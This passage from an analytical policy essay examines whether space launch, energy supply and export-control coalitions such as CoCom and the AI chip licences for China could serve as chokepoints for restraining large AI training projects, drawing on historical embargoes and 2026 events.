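Holders who care about the cargo would have to inspect it on the ground. At the 2025 rate, they would have to cover 325 launches and 4,544 spacecraft a year, though many of the spacecraft are near-identical Starlinks that inspectors could check by sampling at the factory. Inspecting them would take far less work than searching tens of thousands of data centres. But inspection works only if the launching state lets inspectors in, and a state with military satellites has good reasons to refuse.

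### How long denial has lasted

In 1987 seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit exports of rockets and their parts. It is strictest about rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and it covers space launchers because a rocket that can launch a satellite can usually be turned into a missile. The regime now has 35 members, not including China, and has no means of enforcement beyond its members' laws.

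The regime has had some success against programmes that depended on foreign help. Argentina, which relied on European companies for its Condor II missile, cancelled the project in the early 1990s under American pressure.

In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet export agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and get more out of each kilogram of fuel than other types, which matters for lifting heavy satellites to high orbits. The United States said the deal broke the regime's rules and in May 1992 imposed sanctions on both agencies. In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines but keep the technology. India started its own engine project the next year. Its first cryogenic engine failed in flight in April 2010, and the next one to fly succeeded in January 2014.

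India took twenty years to build its own cryogenic engine, longer than any delay that export controls achieved with centrifuges, but that figure may overstate the effect of the denial. India was in less of a hurry because it was flying the Russian engines in the meantime, and in 1994 police arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that proved false. The denial also failed in its stated aim of restraining India's missile programme. The engine is poorly suited to a weapon because a missile crew would have to load liquid hydrogen shortly before firing. India had been able to reach orbit since 1980, and in 2012, still without a working cryogenic engine of its own, it tested a missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

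Goswami argues in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that denial works only when several countries jointly control the supply, the target can't easily build its own capabilities, and no other partner will help. Once Russia backed out, India had no other partner for this technology, but it had capable engineers and a government willing to wait. Goswami thinks countries in India's position can turn denial into a long-term advantage.

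Europe developed its own launcher faster. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch two Franco-German communications satellites only if their owners did not use them commercially. European governments approved their own rocket, Ariane, in 1973, and it reached orbit in December 1979. A rich group of allies needed about six years to get around a restriction milder than an embargo.

North Korea is the hardest counterexample to dismiss, because it is poor and isolated. It first tried to launch a satellite in 1998 and succeeded in December 2012, after three failures. By then the UN Security Council had banned it from launching anything with ballistic missile technology. Other governments could see each attempt, but in those 14 years they found no acceptable way to stop the programme. In November 2023, after two more failures, North Korea put what it called a spy satellite into orbit.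 Sanctions may well have kept its payloads small.

A cheap heavy-lift rocket is much harder to copy than a small rocket. It depends on recovering and reusing the booster, the expensive lower stage. According to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy*, only the United States and China have recovered one. SpaceX first did so in 2015. The Chinese company LandSpace tried and failed in December 2025, as CSIS's *A Match Made Under Heaven* describes, and a CASC subsidiary succeeded in 2026. China was therefore 11 years behind despite its wealth and long-established space programme, and it has made one recovery, compared with SpaceX's 600.

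Space launch is a weak chokepoint for light cargo, because a determined state can reach orbit in about a decade and several already have. It is a strong chokepoint for heavy cargo for now, because heavy launch depends mostly on one American company and a rival that is just learning to reuse its boosters.

### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and Forethought estimates that they produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on Earth. Whether putting panels in orbit is profitable depends mainly on the price of launch, which was about $1,500 a kilogram in early 2026.

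| Launch price per kilogram | What Starship would have to do | What becomes competitive |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Reuse the booster about ten times | Solar power in orbit matches off-grid power on Earth |
| $100 | Reuse both stages about ten times | The whole data centre costs about the same as on Earth |
| $50 | Reuse both stages about 25 times | Power in orbit is cheaper than any current source on Earth |

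Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on track. It doubts they will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first.

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, is much less optimistic. The model it uses puts the five-year cost of 1 gigawatt, excluding chips, at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. Most of the disagreement is about satellite costs rather than launch costs. Even with launch at $1 a kilogram, the model's orbital cost is $58.9 billion, while Forethought's middle scenario, at $100 a kilogram, leaves only about $9 billion for everything except the computing hardware. The two estimates can't both be close to correct, and nobody has yet built a satellite of this kind at scale to test them.

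Work on orbital data centres is nevertheless going ahead. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to operate up to a million data centre satellites, a project called Starmind. A few days later, Nvidia announced a computer designed with SpaceX for these satellites (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google has announced its own project, and a Chinese constellation with 12 working satellites has already run a language model in orbit.

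In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet of satellites at most. The licence requires only one satellite by November 2033. SpaceX's goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 for Starship. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but that doesn't affect the launch arithmetic.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). It did so again in November, but EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026) reports that a fault sent the booster into the sea and left the planned recovery of both stages incomplete. The lower prices in the table depend on routine recovery of both stages.

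A pilot fleet could still matter for restraint. At 41 tonnes per megawatt, 145 full Starship flights would carry about half a gigawatt, roughly five times the power that 100,000 H100s need. Forethought thinks slow links between satellites will confine them to running finished models, at least early on. NSDPI expects training to be among the first uses, because it tolerates delays in communicating with the ground. If Forethought is right, training methods that need little traffic between distant sites would make the slow links less of a limit too.

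The satellites would be easy to find, because of their large panels and warm radiators, but very hard to inspect. Whoever controls launch would keep some leverage over them once they were in orbit, since dead chips can't be replaced there and new capacity would have to be launched. Forethought assumes a loss of 9 percent of the computing power each year, so a fleet that received no replacements would still have about 62 percent after five years. Withholding launches would therefore be a slow way to reduce computing power compared with cutting off the electricity.

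SpaceX has the rockets, and since acquiring xAI it has also run a leading AI laboratory. Any restraint on computing in orbit would therefore have to bind the company that everyone else depends on to get there.

### When industry in space can supply itself

Refusing launches can restrain a data centre in orbit because every replacement has to come from Earth. It would have no effect on an established space industry that could mine, refine and build copies of its own machines, so whoever controls launch must stop the first cargo that could start one.

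Nobody knows how heavy that cargo would be. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied why no aliens have reached us by working out how hard it would be to send self-copying machines to other galaxies. They assumed that the machine that arrives would have a mass of 30 grams. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design that used conservative technology and needed 500 years to copy itself.

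The 30-gram figure assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that any task a person can perform can be automated. An acorn can weigh a gram and grow into a tree that makes more acorns, and the instructions for a replicator might fit in a few grams of material that stores data as densely as DNA. But an acorn grows in soil and air that suit it, and an oak contains no lasers or computers. Armstrong and Sandberg were describing what physics allows over the next few millennia, and they say it is much harder to estimate when anyone could build such a replicator.

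A holder could restrict a 500-tonne cargo far more easily than a 30-gram one. The larger cargo would take four Starship flights, or nearly two years of CASC's launches at its 2025 rate, and inspectors could hardly miss it. Someone could hide the smaller one inside any satellite, and North Korea could launch it. As the technology improved, the holder would have to search every object that leaves the Earth instead of only limiting heavy cargo.

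Growth after arrival could be fast. Armstrong and Sandberg model dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that a tenth of the energy goes into launching material into space, that half of the planet's material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors, which then power more mining. In their model, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

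The project would be easiest to stop in its early years, when there is also the least to see. Stopping it would also take time. NASA's Messenger probe took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury, so holders who set out once the damage was obvious would arrive after it was over.

Rockets would no longer be a chokepoint for going further, either. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes carry rockets only to slow down. Fixed launchers in space, such as long electromagnetic guns, accelerate the probes. In the most energy-intensive case with the 30-gram machine, the swarm needs six hours of sunlight to send probes towards every galaxy they could reach. With the 500-tonne machine, the same launch would take up to 11,400 years, a short time on a galactic scale but long enough for people on Earth to object.

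A real settlement would probably become independent of Earth gradually. Suppose it adds 1,000 tonnes of equipment a year and makes 90 percent of it locally. It needs the other 100 tonnes from Earth, and those who control launch can stop its growth by refusing to send them, once its stores run out. If it makes 99 percent, it needs only 10 tonnes, and many more launchers could supply it. At 99.99 percent, it needs 100 kilograms. The last imports would be light goods that are hardest to make, very likely advanced chips, so control of chipmaking might provide leverage for longer than control of launch.

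## Energy

Energy as a whole has even fewer substitutes than plutonium, because no discovery will let anyone do without it. But holders sell it as oil, gas, coal or electricity, and a buyer who loses one of these can often use another. Withholding fuel from a forbidden project also takes it from farms and hospitals, so a holder has to do a great deal of harm to reach one target.

### The Arab oil embargo of 1973

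In October 1973, while Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, Gulf exporters raised the price of oil by 70 percent, to over $5 a barrel. The next day Arab ministers agreed to cut production by 5 percent. CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* recounts that when President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel, the ministers stopped all shipments to the United States and reduced supplies to some buyers in Western Europe and Japan.

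The embargo and the production cut had very different effects. Oil from one country can usually replace oil from another. If a Saudi cargo meant for New Jersey goes to Italy instead, the Nigerian cargo Italy would have used can go to New Jersey. Resources' *Forty years later an oil crisis retrospective* concludes that this rerouting spared the intended targets any major loss of supply, and calls the embargo a token gesture.

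The production cut reduced the oil available to all buyers. The average price of Arabian Light crude rose from $2.83 a barrel in 1973 to $10.41 in 1974, according to World Oil (2013). Fortune (2023) attributes the damage to the exporters' dominance of world supply and to oil's share of all energy, which was then almost half. Other factors probably contributed to the price rise. American demand had been growing quickly, and Resources' *Reflections on the oil shock of 40 years ago* notes that net imports rose from 22 percent of the country's oil in 1965 to 37 percent in 1973. Nervous importers were also building up stocks, and American price controls discouraged new domestic drilling.

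The Arab exporters could therefore make oil expensive for everyone, but they couldn't keep it from one country, as enforcing restraint would require. They lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, although Israel still held most of the land they had demanded it give up. That year, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports, so another embargo would have to last longer to hurt them.

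### Russia's gas cut in 2022

Gas should be a better chokepoint than oil because much of it travels through pipelines that nobody can reroute. In 2021 Germany got 55 percent of its gas from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, German economists argued fiercely over what a complete cutoff would do.

In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) revisit that argument, in which they had taken part. They and their coauthors had predicted that a cutoff would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations had put the loss at 6 to 12 percent, and the head of the chemical company BASF had warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War.

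Russia reduced the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. German output fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of the year and then stagnated. Germany bought gas from other countries and cut its total gas use by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. Production of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent, but the rest of industry hardly suffered, partly because firms could import those goods.

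These outcomes aren't strictly comparable with the forecasts, which measured losses against a Germany that still had Russian gas. But Moll and colleagues point out that the 12 percent forecast could be right only if the German economy would have grown by about 12 percent with Russian gas.

The gloomiest forecasts were wrong for much the same reason as the wartime bombing models that Mancur Olson criticised, which assumed that nobody substitutes. If *g* is the fraction of gas that remains and *s* is the share of gas in total costs, a standard production function gives the fraction of output that remains as

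*Y* = (*s* *g*^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is zero, output falls in proportion to gas, so a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent. Moll and colleagues calculate that with σ at only 0.05, the same cut reduces output by 2.7 percent. Setting *s* at 1 percent reproduces their figure and gives the losses from other cuts.

| Cut in gas | Output lost, σ = 0 | Output lost, σ = 0.05 |
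|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |

A country suffers almost no harm from losing the first tenth of its gas, because buyers cut their least valuable uses first. Losing half would be a disaster even with some substitution. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas but couldn't impose a cut that deep, because other producers made up much of the difference.

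Russia may have gained more from threatening to cut off Germany's gas than from doing it. Germany kept buying Russian gas after the invasion because its government feared an economic catastrophe, and many people thought the same fear made it more cautious about helping Ukraine. Such a threat can win concessions for a while, but it would be much less useful against a government in Germany's position that had decided to pursue a forbidden project. After a cutoff, that government would still have had 80 percent of its gas and could have supplied the project first.

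### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when war in the Middle East nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), oil flow through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million from March through May. The loss equaled about a sixth of world oil consumption. One benchmark price reached a record $144 a barrel.

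Yet the IEA estimated that world demand in the second quarter was only about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Stocks provided another 3.8 million barrels a day, with help from the largest emergency release the agency has organised. Roughly half of the missing oil was replaced through pipelines that avoid the strait, by other exporters and from a surplus that predated the war. Saudi Arabia more than doubled its exports from a port on the Red Sea.

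Qatar's liquefied natural gas had no other export route, but it was still largely replaceable. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates lost over 300 million cubic metres a day of supply, and IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets* reports that producers elsewhere offset about three-quarters of the loss.

Economists again expected worse than what has happened so far. In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described a severe scenario in which the energy shock lasted into 2027 and world growth dropped to 2 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to Fortune's *IMF slashes global growth forecast* (2026). In September the IMF still expected growth of around 3 percent for 2026, as the Irish Examiner's *IMF: World has weathered energy shock* reports. But spending on AI was also lifting growth, so the figure understates the damage.

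Most of the people who bore that damage had nothing to do with the war. More than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30 percent of their oil through the strait. More than 30 percent of the world's trade in urea, a fertiliser, also passes through it, as does much of the cooking gas that Asian households use. A coalition that tried to stop one laboratory by closing a strait would find it hard to justify such widespread harm.

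Even control of the strait was partial. In November, Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day, about 80 percent of the prewar amount, according to the Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). Two-thirds of it went through the strait in tankers that sailed at night under American protection, with their location transmitters off. The arrangement is expensive and dangerous, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

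The need for the Strait of Hormuz will shrink the longer shipping there is in danger. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that Gulf producers are pursuing new pipelines with a combined capacity of about 7 million barrels a day, and that African and Asian countries are rapidly importing more solar panels and batteries. In an IEA scenario where the risk to shipping is prolonged, the oil that has to pass through the strait falls to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and to under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The IEA does not present this as a forecast, but if it is roughly right, a natural chokepoint would lose nine-tenths of its importance within ten years of somebody using it.

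### Why large use is hard to hide

Energy does much better on visibility. Energy can't disappear, so any energy that enters a site must leave it or stay there in some form. An aluminium smelter stores a good part of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy. A data centre stores almost none, its only moving parts are fans and pumps, and the signals it sends through optical fibres carry negligible power. So at a steady temperature, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts of electricity gives off 100 megawatts of heat.

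The operator can't turn that heat back into much electricity either. The largest fraction of heat that any engine can convert into work is

1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the cooling water leaves the chips at 45°C (318 kelvin) and the air outside is at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is about 8 percent. Real engines would recover less, and whatever the operator did recover would become heat as soon as the chips used it.

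A large AI data centre needs a lot of equipment to remove its heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.45 megajoules, so a 100-megawatt site that relied on evaporation would lose about 41 litres of water a second, or 3,500 tonnes a day. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that racks of AI chips produce so much heat in such a small space that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it.

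A determined state could make the heat less obvious by discharging it into a river. A river that carries 100 cubic metres of water a second would warm by only about a quarter of a degree if it absorbed 100 megawatts, and a thermal camera could easily miss that. The United States regulates such discharges because they can harm wildlife, but a government hiding a project might ignore that harm. Even if inspectors detected the heat, they could learn only how much energy the site used and would still have to find out what it was doing.

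There may also be little time to respond after detection. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes around two years to build, but reports that xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. If the holders need six months to respond, they would be too late for a site like that even if they noticed it on the first day.

Outsiders who find a site still can't switch it off. The government of the country where the site stands usually controls the grid and can disconnect a rule-breaking company within minutes, which makes electricity an excellent chokepoint against companies. But if the government itself wants the project, it controls the power and is also the one to be restrained, so foreigners can cut the power only by sabotage or war.

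### Turbines and transformers

Foreign suppliers might have more influence over the machines that produce and deliver electricity. The blades of a large gas turbine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and few companies can make them. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries sell most of the world's large gas turbines. By 2025 they had so many orders that a new customer could expect to wait several years. Many more companies make large transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel long distances, but buyers often had to wait two years or more for those too.

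A long queue for turbines makes a refusal more effective, because a rejected buyer can't quickly get one from another supplier. But the queue itself doesn't control who gets turbines. It delays everyone, and a buyer who pays enough can move up or buy a turbine from somebody further ahead. Full order books also encourage manufacturers to expand and new ones to enter, so current waiting times are weak evidence of how strong the chokepoint will be in twenty years.

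Substitution is an even bigger problem. A country without large gas turbines can still generate electricity from coal-fired steam, water, wind or sunlight. China already gets most of its electricity from those four sources and makes the equipment for all of them. It also makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels, so a Western embargo on turbines would send other buyers to Chinese suppliers. The embargo would affect existing power stations only by cutting off spare parts and maintenance.

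### Power plants beside the data centre

Many American data-centre builders must wait years for a grid connection, so some have built power plants on site that don't need a large turbine.

Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* used permits and satellite images to count how many of these plants exist. Developers had built four data centres with on-site power in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. Most of that belongs to xAI, which bought or leased mobile gas turbines for its two sites near Memphis. Nearly 60 of them now provide 1.5 gigawatts, or about 25 megawatts each. Three or four of the largest turbines could supply as much power, but using smaller ones let xAI avoid the wait for those. Other developers planned to use old jet engines from Boeing 747s.

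| Date | On-site capacity at American data centres |
|---|---|
| Already built | 2 GW |
| End of 2026, expected | 3 GW |
| End of 2027, with many delays | 5 GW |
| End of 2027, if every project with a tenant is on time | 13 GW |

These projects bypass the electricity company but still need government approval. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, which was to have its own 2.45-gigawatt plant. The project will probably miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air-quality permit for a 400-megawatt plant. A government could therefore still restrain companies on its own territory by blocking pipelines or withholding permits.

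Solar power with batteries would also remove the need for a pipeline. A site that needs 100 megawatts around the clock, in a place where panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, would need at least 400 megawatts of panels and about 1,500 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 15-hour night. Cloudy weeks would require more of both, or a generator. Once the owner has the panels, they can run for about 25 years without fuel that someone could cut off. But they would cover several square kilometres, making the site even easier to see than one that burns gas.

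Data-centre companies have so far used solar power mainly to supplement gas. Microsoft, for example, plans a 250-megawatt solar project linked to its data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, but Epoch AI notes that the electricity will offset the site's use of gas power instead of running the site. A data centre in orbit would go furthest in relying on solar power.

### When electricity becomes a limit

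How much an electricity shortage restrains an actor depends on the project's size relative to the country's electricity generation. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and compares this with what several countries generated in 2024. The largest site it knew of, Microsoft's Fairwater, is due to need 3.3 gigawatts. The last row makes the same comparison for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which draws about 130 megawatts.

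| Power needed | United States | China | Japan | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | 5% | 2.5% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 3.3 GW | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.13 GW | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

To match the whole American AI industry, Britain would need to nearly double its electricity supply, and France would need to increase its supply by half. Electricity therefore limits who can compete at the largest scale, but for the next few years it will least limit the United States and China, the two countries a coalition would have most trouble restraining.

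Electricity would not prevent Britain from running a single forbidden project if the government could spare 5 percent of the country's supply. That would be about 1.7 gigawatts, enough for 1.3 million H100s. At half speed, those chips would finish a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which was frontier scale at the end of 2025, in about four weeks. Britain would, however, have great difficulty getting that many chips.

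Electricity is hardly a constraint at the much lower limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s at half speed uses about 360 megawatt-hours, roughly what forty American homes use in a year. Electricity also became much less of a constraint on uranium enrichment when the centrifuge made plants like the one at Oak Ridge unnecessary.

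## Holding a chokepoint together without a world government

In the town that banned fireworks, the ban depends on two shopkeepers who lose money by keeping their promise. One might secretly sell a few rockets to a good customer. They might disagree about whether the ban covers sparklers, or either might make an exception for his own daughter's wedding. Holders of a real chokepoint face the same temptations, and when they are sovereign states, no higher authority can hold them to their agreement, so an input can meet all four criteria and still fail to restrain anyone.

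### CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members had no treaty, but they agreed in Paris on lists of banned goods, and each government enforced the lists at home. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) uses CoCom's history to judge the current American controls on China.

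CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow. American officials later concluded that knowing how to make a product mattered more than the product itself, and such knowledge usually has civilian uses too. An influential 1976 report even favoured controlling ordinary business computers, because familiarity with them would prepare Soviet society to use advanced technology. Presidents also restricted goods to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated acts, such as putting a dissident on trial. Members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, so officials preferred to ban too much. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that ordinary shops sold.

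A longer list gave members more reasons to ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s there were thousands of exceptions each year. One let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The best-known breach came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had new, quieter propellers that made them much harder to track. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which ended up in a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government excused those sales as only slightly above CoCom's limits.

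Toshiba's change of mind is easy to understand, because a refusal always costs the seller its profit but keeps the goods from the target only if every other seller refuses too. Suppose a holder values keeping the input from the target at 100 and the profit from selling at 60, and two other producers each have an independent chance *q* of refusing. Refusing is then worth 100*q*² to the holder. If *q* is 90 percent, refusing is worth 81 and the holder refuses. If *q* drops to 70 percent, refusing is worth 49 and the holder sells, although it wants restraint as much as before. A rumour that another seller is cheating can therefore break an embargo by making holders less confident that the others will refuse.

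A sole producer at one stage of production doesn't have this problem, but it may be tempted to sell and leave it to those who control other stages to refuse.

CoCom's members also fought over whether one member could impose its rules on another's companies. When Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to companies in allied countries. European firms were then working on a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, and the embargo had little effect on the Soviet Union.

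Over time, this kind of pressure also leads foreign manufacturers to stop using American parts so that they can escape American law. Lind and Mastanduno blame such rules for a drop in American companies' share of the satellite market, from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

The allies had all these quarrels over a bloc that accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so they would have to give up much more in a similar embargo against it.

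### Was the delay worth it?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both come from officials with an interest in strict controls. Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

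The CoCom embargo may have been worthwhile even if it delayed the Soviet Union by only a few years. Both sides in an arms race keep improving their weapons, so a steady lead gives an advantage in each new generation. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal technology, but by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, the West had newer technology. The allies lost little trade to the embargo. It had to last only as long as the rivalry, and CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union by more than two years. A coalition attempting restraint could use a similar delay to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

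Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy itself caused much of the country's technological lag. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little to gain from new methods, so stolen technology rarely spread beyond the plant that received it. Chinese companies are far better at absorbing the technology they get. A technological lead also isn't the same as restraint, since the Soviet Union posed a serious military threat for four decades despite being several years behind.

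### Selling AI chips to China

A single holder can also fail to keep to its own limits. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how chip controls have tightened "in fits and starts" since 2022. Some of the main decisions since the start of 2025 tightened the controls, and others loosened them.

| Date | American decision | Effect on sales |
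|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Creates a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Restricts the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it won't enforce the worldwide system | Looser |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-best chip | Looser |
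| November 2026 | Restricts remote use by Chinese companies and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The United States reportedly allowed exports of the H20 chip to China again in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that trading away export controls in this way compromises the controls' purpose of limiting China's military power.

The H200 decision also gave the American government a share of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that chips made in Taiwan first go to the United States for testing, where they incur a 25 percent import tariff, and then on to China. Chips for many American uses are exempt. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews such sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The arrangement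 may be illegal, because American law forbids fees in connection with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences even if they won. Because the government collects a quarter of the value of each shipment, it has a financial reason to approve more of them.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (19 November 2026). Some of the chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that the head of the export-control bureau pushed staff to approve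 H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100. If most of the approved chips are H200s, they would provide more computing power than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. The exports that a chokepoint's holder licenses can therefore matter more than smuggling.

Far fewer chips have reached China than the United States has approved. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the records, which cover licences up to May, mark the chips as approved but not shipped. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter and then stopped shipping, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At about $31,000 a chip, that would be fewer than 80,000 chips. The low number is weak evidence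 of American restraint, because the Chinese government was also scrutinising the purchases, as *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July.

The rule of November 2026 closes a different gap by requiring data centres anywhere in the world that use controlled chips to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s supply. The rule also formally cancels most of the worldwide system that the government had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

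The limit changed direction several times in two years, under pressure from a trade dispute, a company's sales and Congress. This would be fairly ordinary for a government that wanted concessions, since a threat is useful only if the holder can withdraw it. But it is discouraging for restraint, because a restraint meant to last fifty years would have to survive many more such pressures.

### Promising to use less power

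Clayton and colleagues argue that holders have a selfish reason to limit their own demands. In their model, other countries first decide how much to rely on the holder and how much to spend on alternatives. A holder without limits then demands so much that the target is no better off than if it had been cut off. Countries foresee this, so they plan only for how well they would do if cut off. In the simplest version of the model, every country abandons the holder's financial system for its own, although all would be better off sharing one that nobody used for coercion.

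Suppose a target gets 100 a year in value with access to an input and 40 without it. The target can also spend 10 a year on an alternative that raises the 40 to 70.

| Situation | Holder collects | Target keeps | Gap between having access and doing without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on demands, no alternative | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| No limit on demands, target builds alternative | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Holder never demands more than 35, no alternative | 35 | 65 | 60 |

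Without a limit, the target builds the alternative because it then keeps 60 instead of 40. With the limit, it keeps 65 by not building. The holder then collects 35 instead of 30, and its threat of a cutoff remains much stronger because the target has no alternative ready. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful countries support international organisations partly because rules that bind only the powerful country can still preserve its power.

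A coalition that wants restraint could promise to withhold its input from one forbidden activity and never to withhold it for any other reason. Most countries have no plans for that activity, so they would have little reason to pay for alternative producers, and a state that did want to break the rule would have fewer places to buy. The promise wouldn't reassure that state, because it objects to the one limit that remains. The promise also has to be believable, and a government that has recently traded chips for minerals would find it hard to convince others that it will never do so again.

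### Rivals who can stop each other

Even a holder of a chokepoint that never bullies its customers may itself do what the chokepoint is meant to prevent. The United States and Britain tried to control the supply of uranium so that only they would have the bomb.

The holders of a chokepoint are easier to restrain if rivals control different links of the same supply chain. Suppose country A makes the only machines for a product and country B refines the only metal those machines can use. Neither can make the product alone, so each can block the other's project by withholding its machines or metal, without any authority above them.

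Such a veto lasts only as long as both links are hard to replace. If A could produce its own metal in four years and B would need 15 to build its own machines, the arrangement binds A for four years. After that, A can go ahead alone and still stop B. If A already has enough metal in stock for the project, B has no veto. Because B can foresee when its veto will expire, it has a reason to use its leverage early, perhaps for something unrelated to the restraint.

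The veto also does nothing if A and B agree to go ahead together. Adding holders makes such a deal harder to reach, but it also makes harmless uses easier to block. If five holders each have an independent 10 percent chance of refusing a harmless request, they block 41 percent of such requests.

Giving each country a veto over an activity supports restraint, because any disagreement leaves the activity forbidden, but a veto over enforcement can let a violator continue. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement on superintelligence contains both kinds of veto. Medium-sized training runs need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so either country can stop one. But the agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist of those two countries, must be unanimous to approve a short-notice inspection, so a country that was cheating could block the inspection that would expose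 it.

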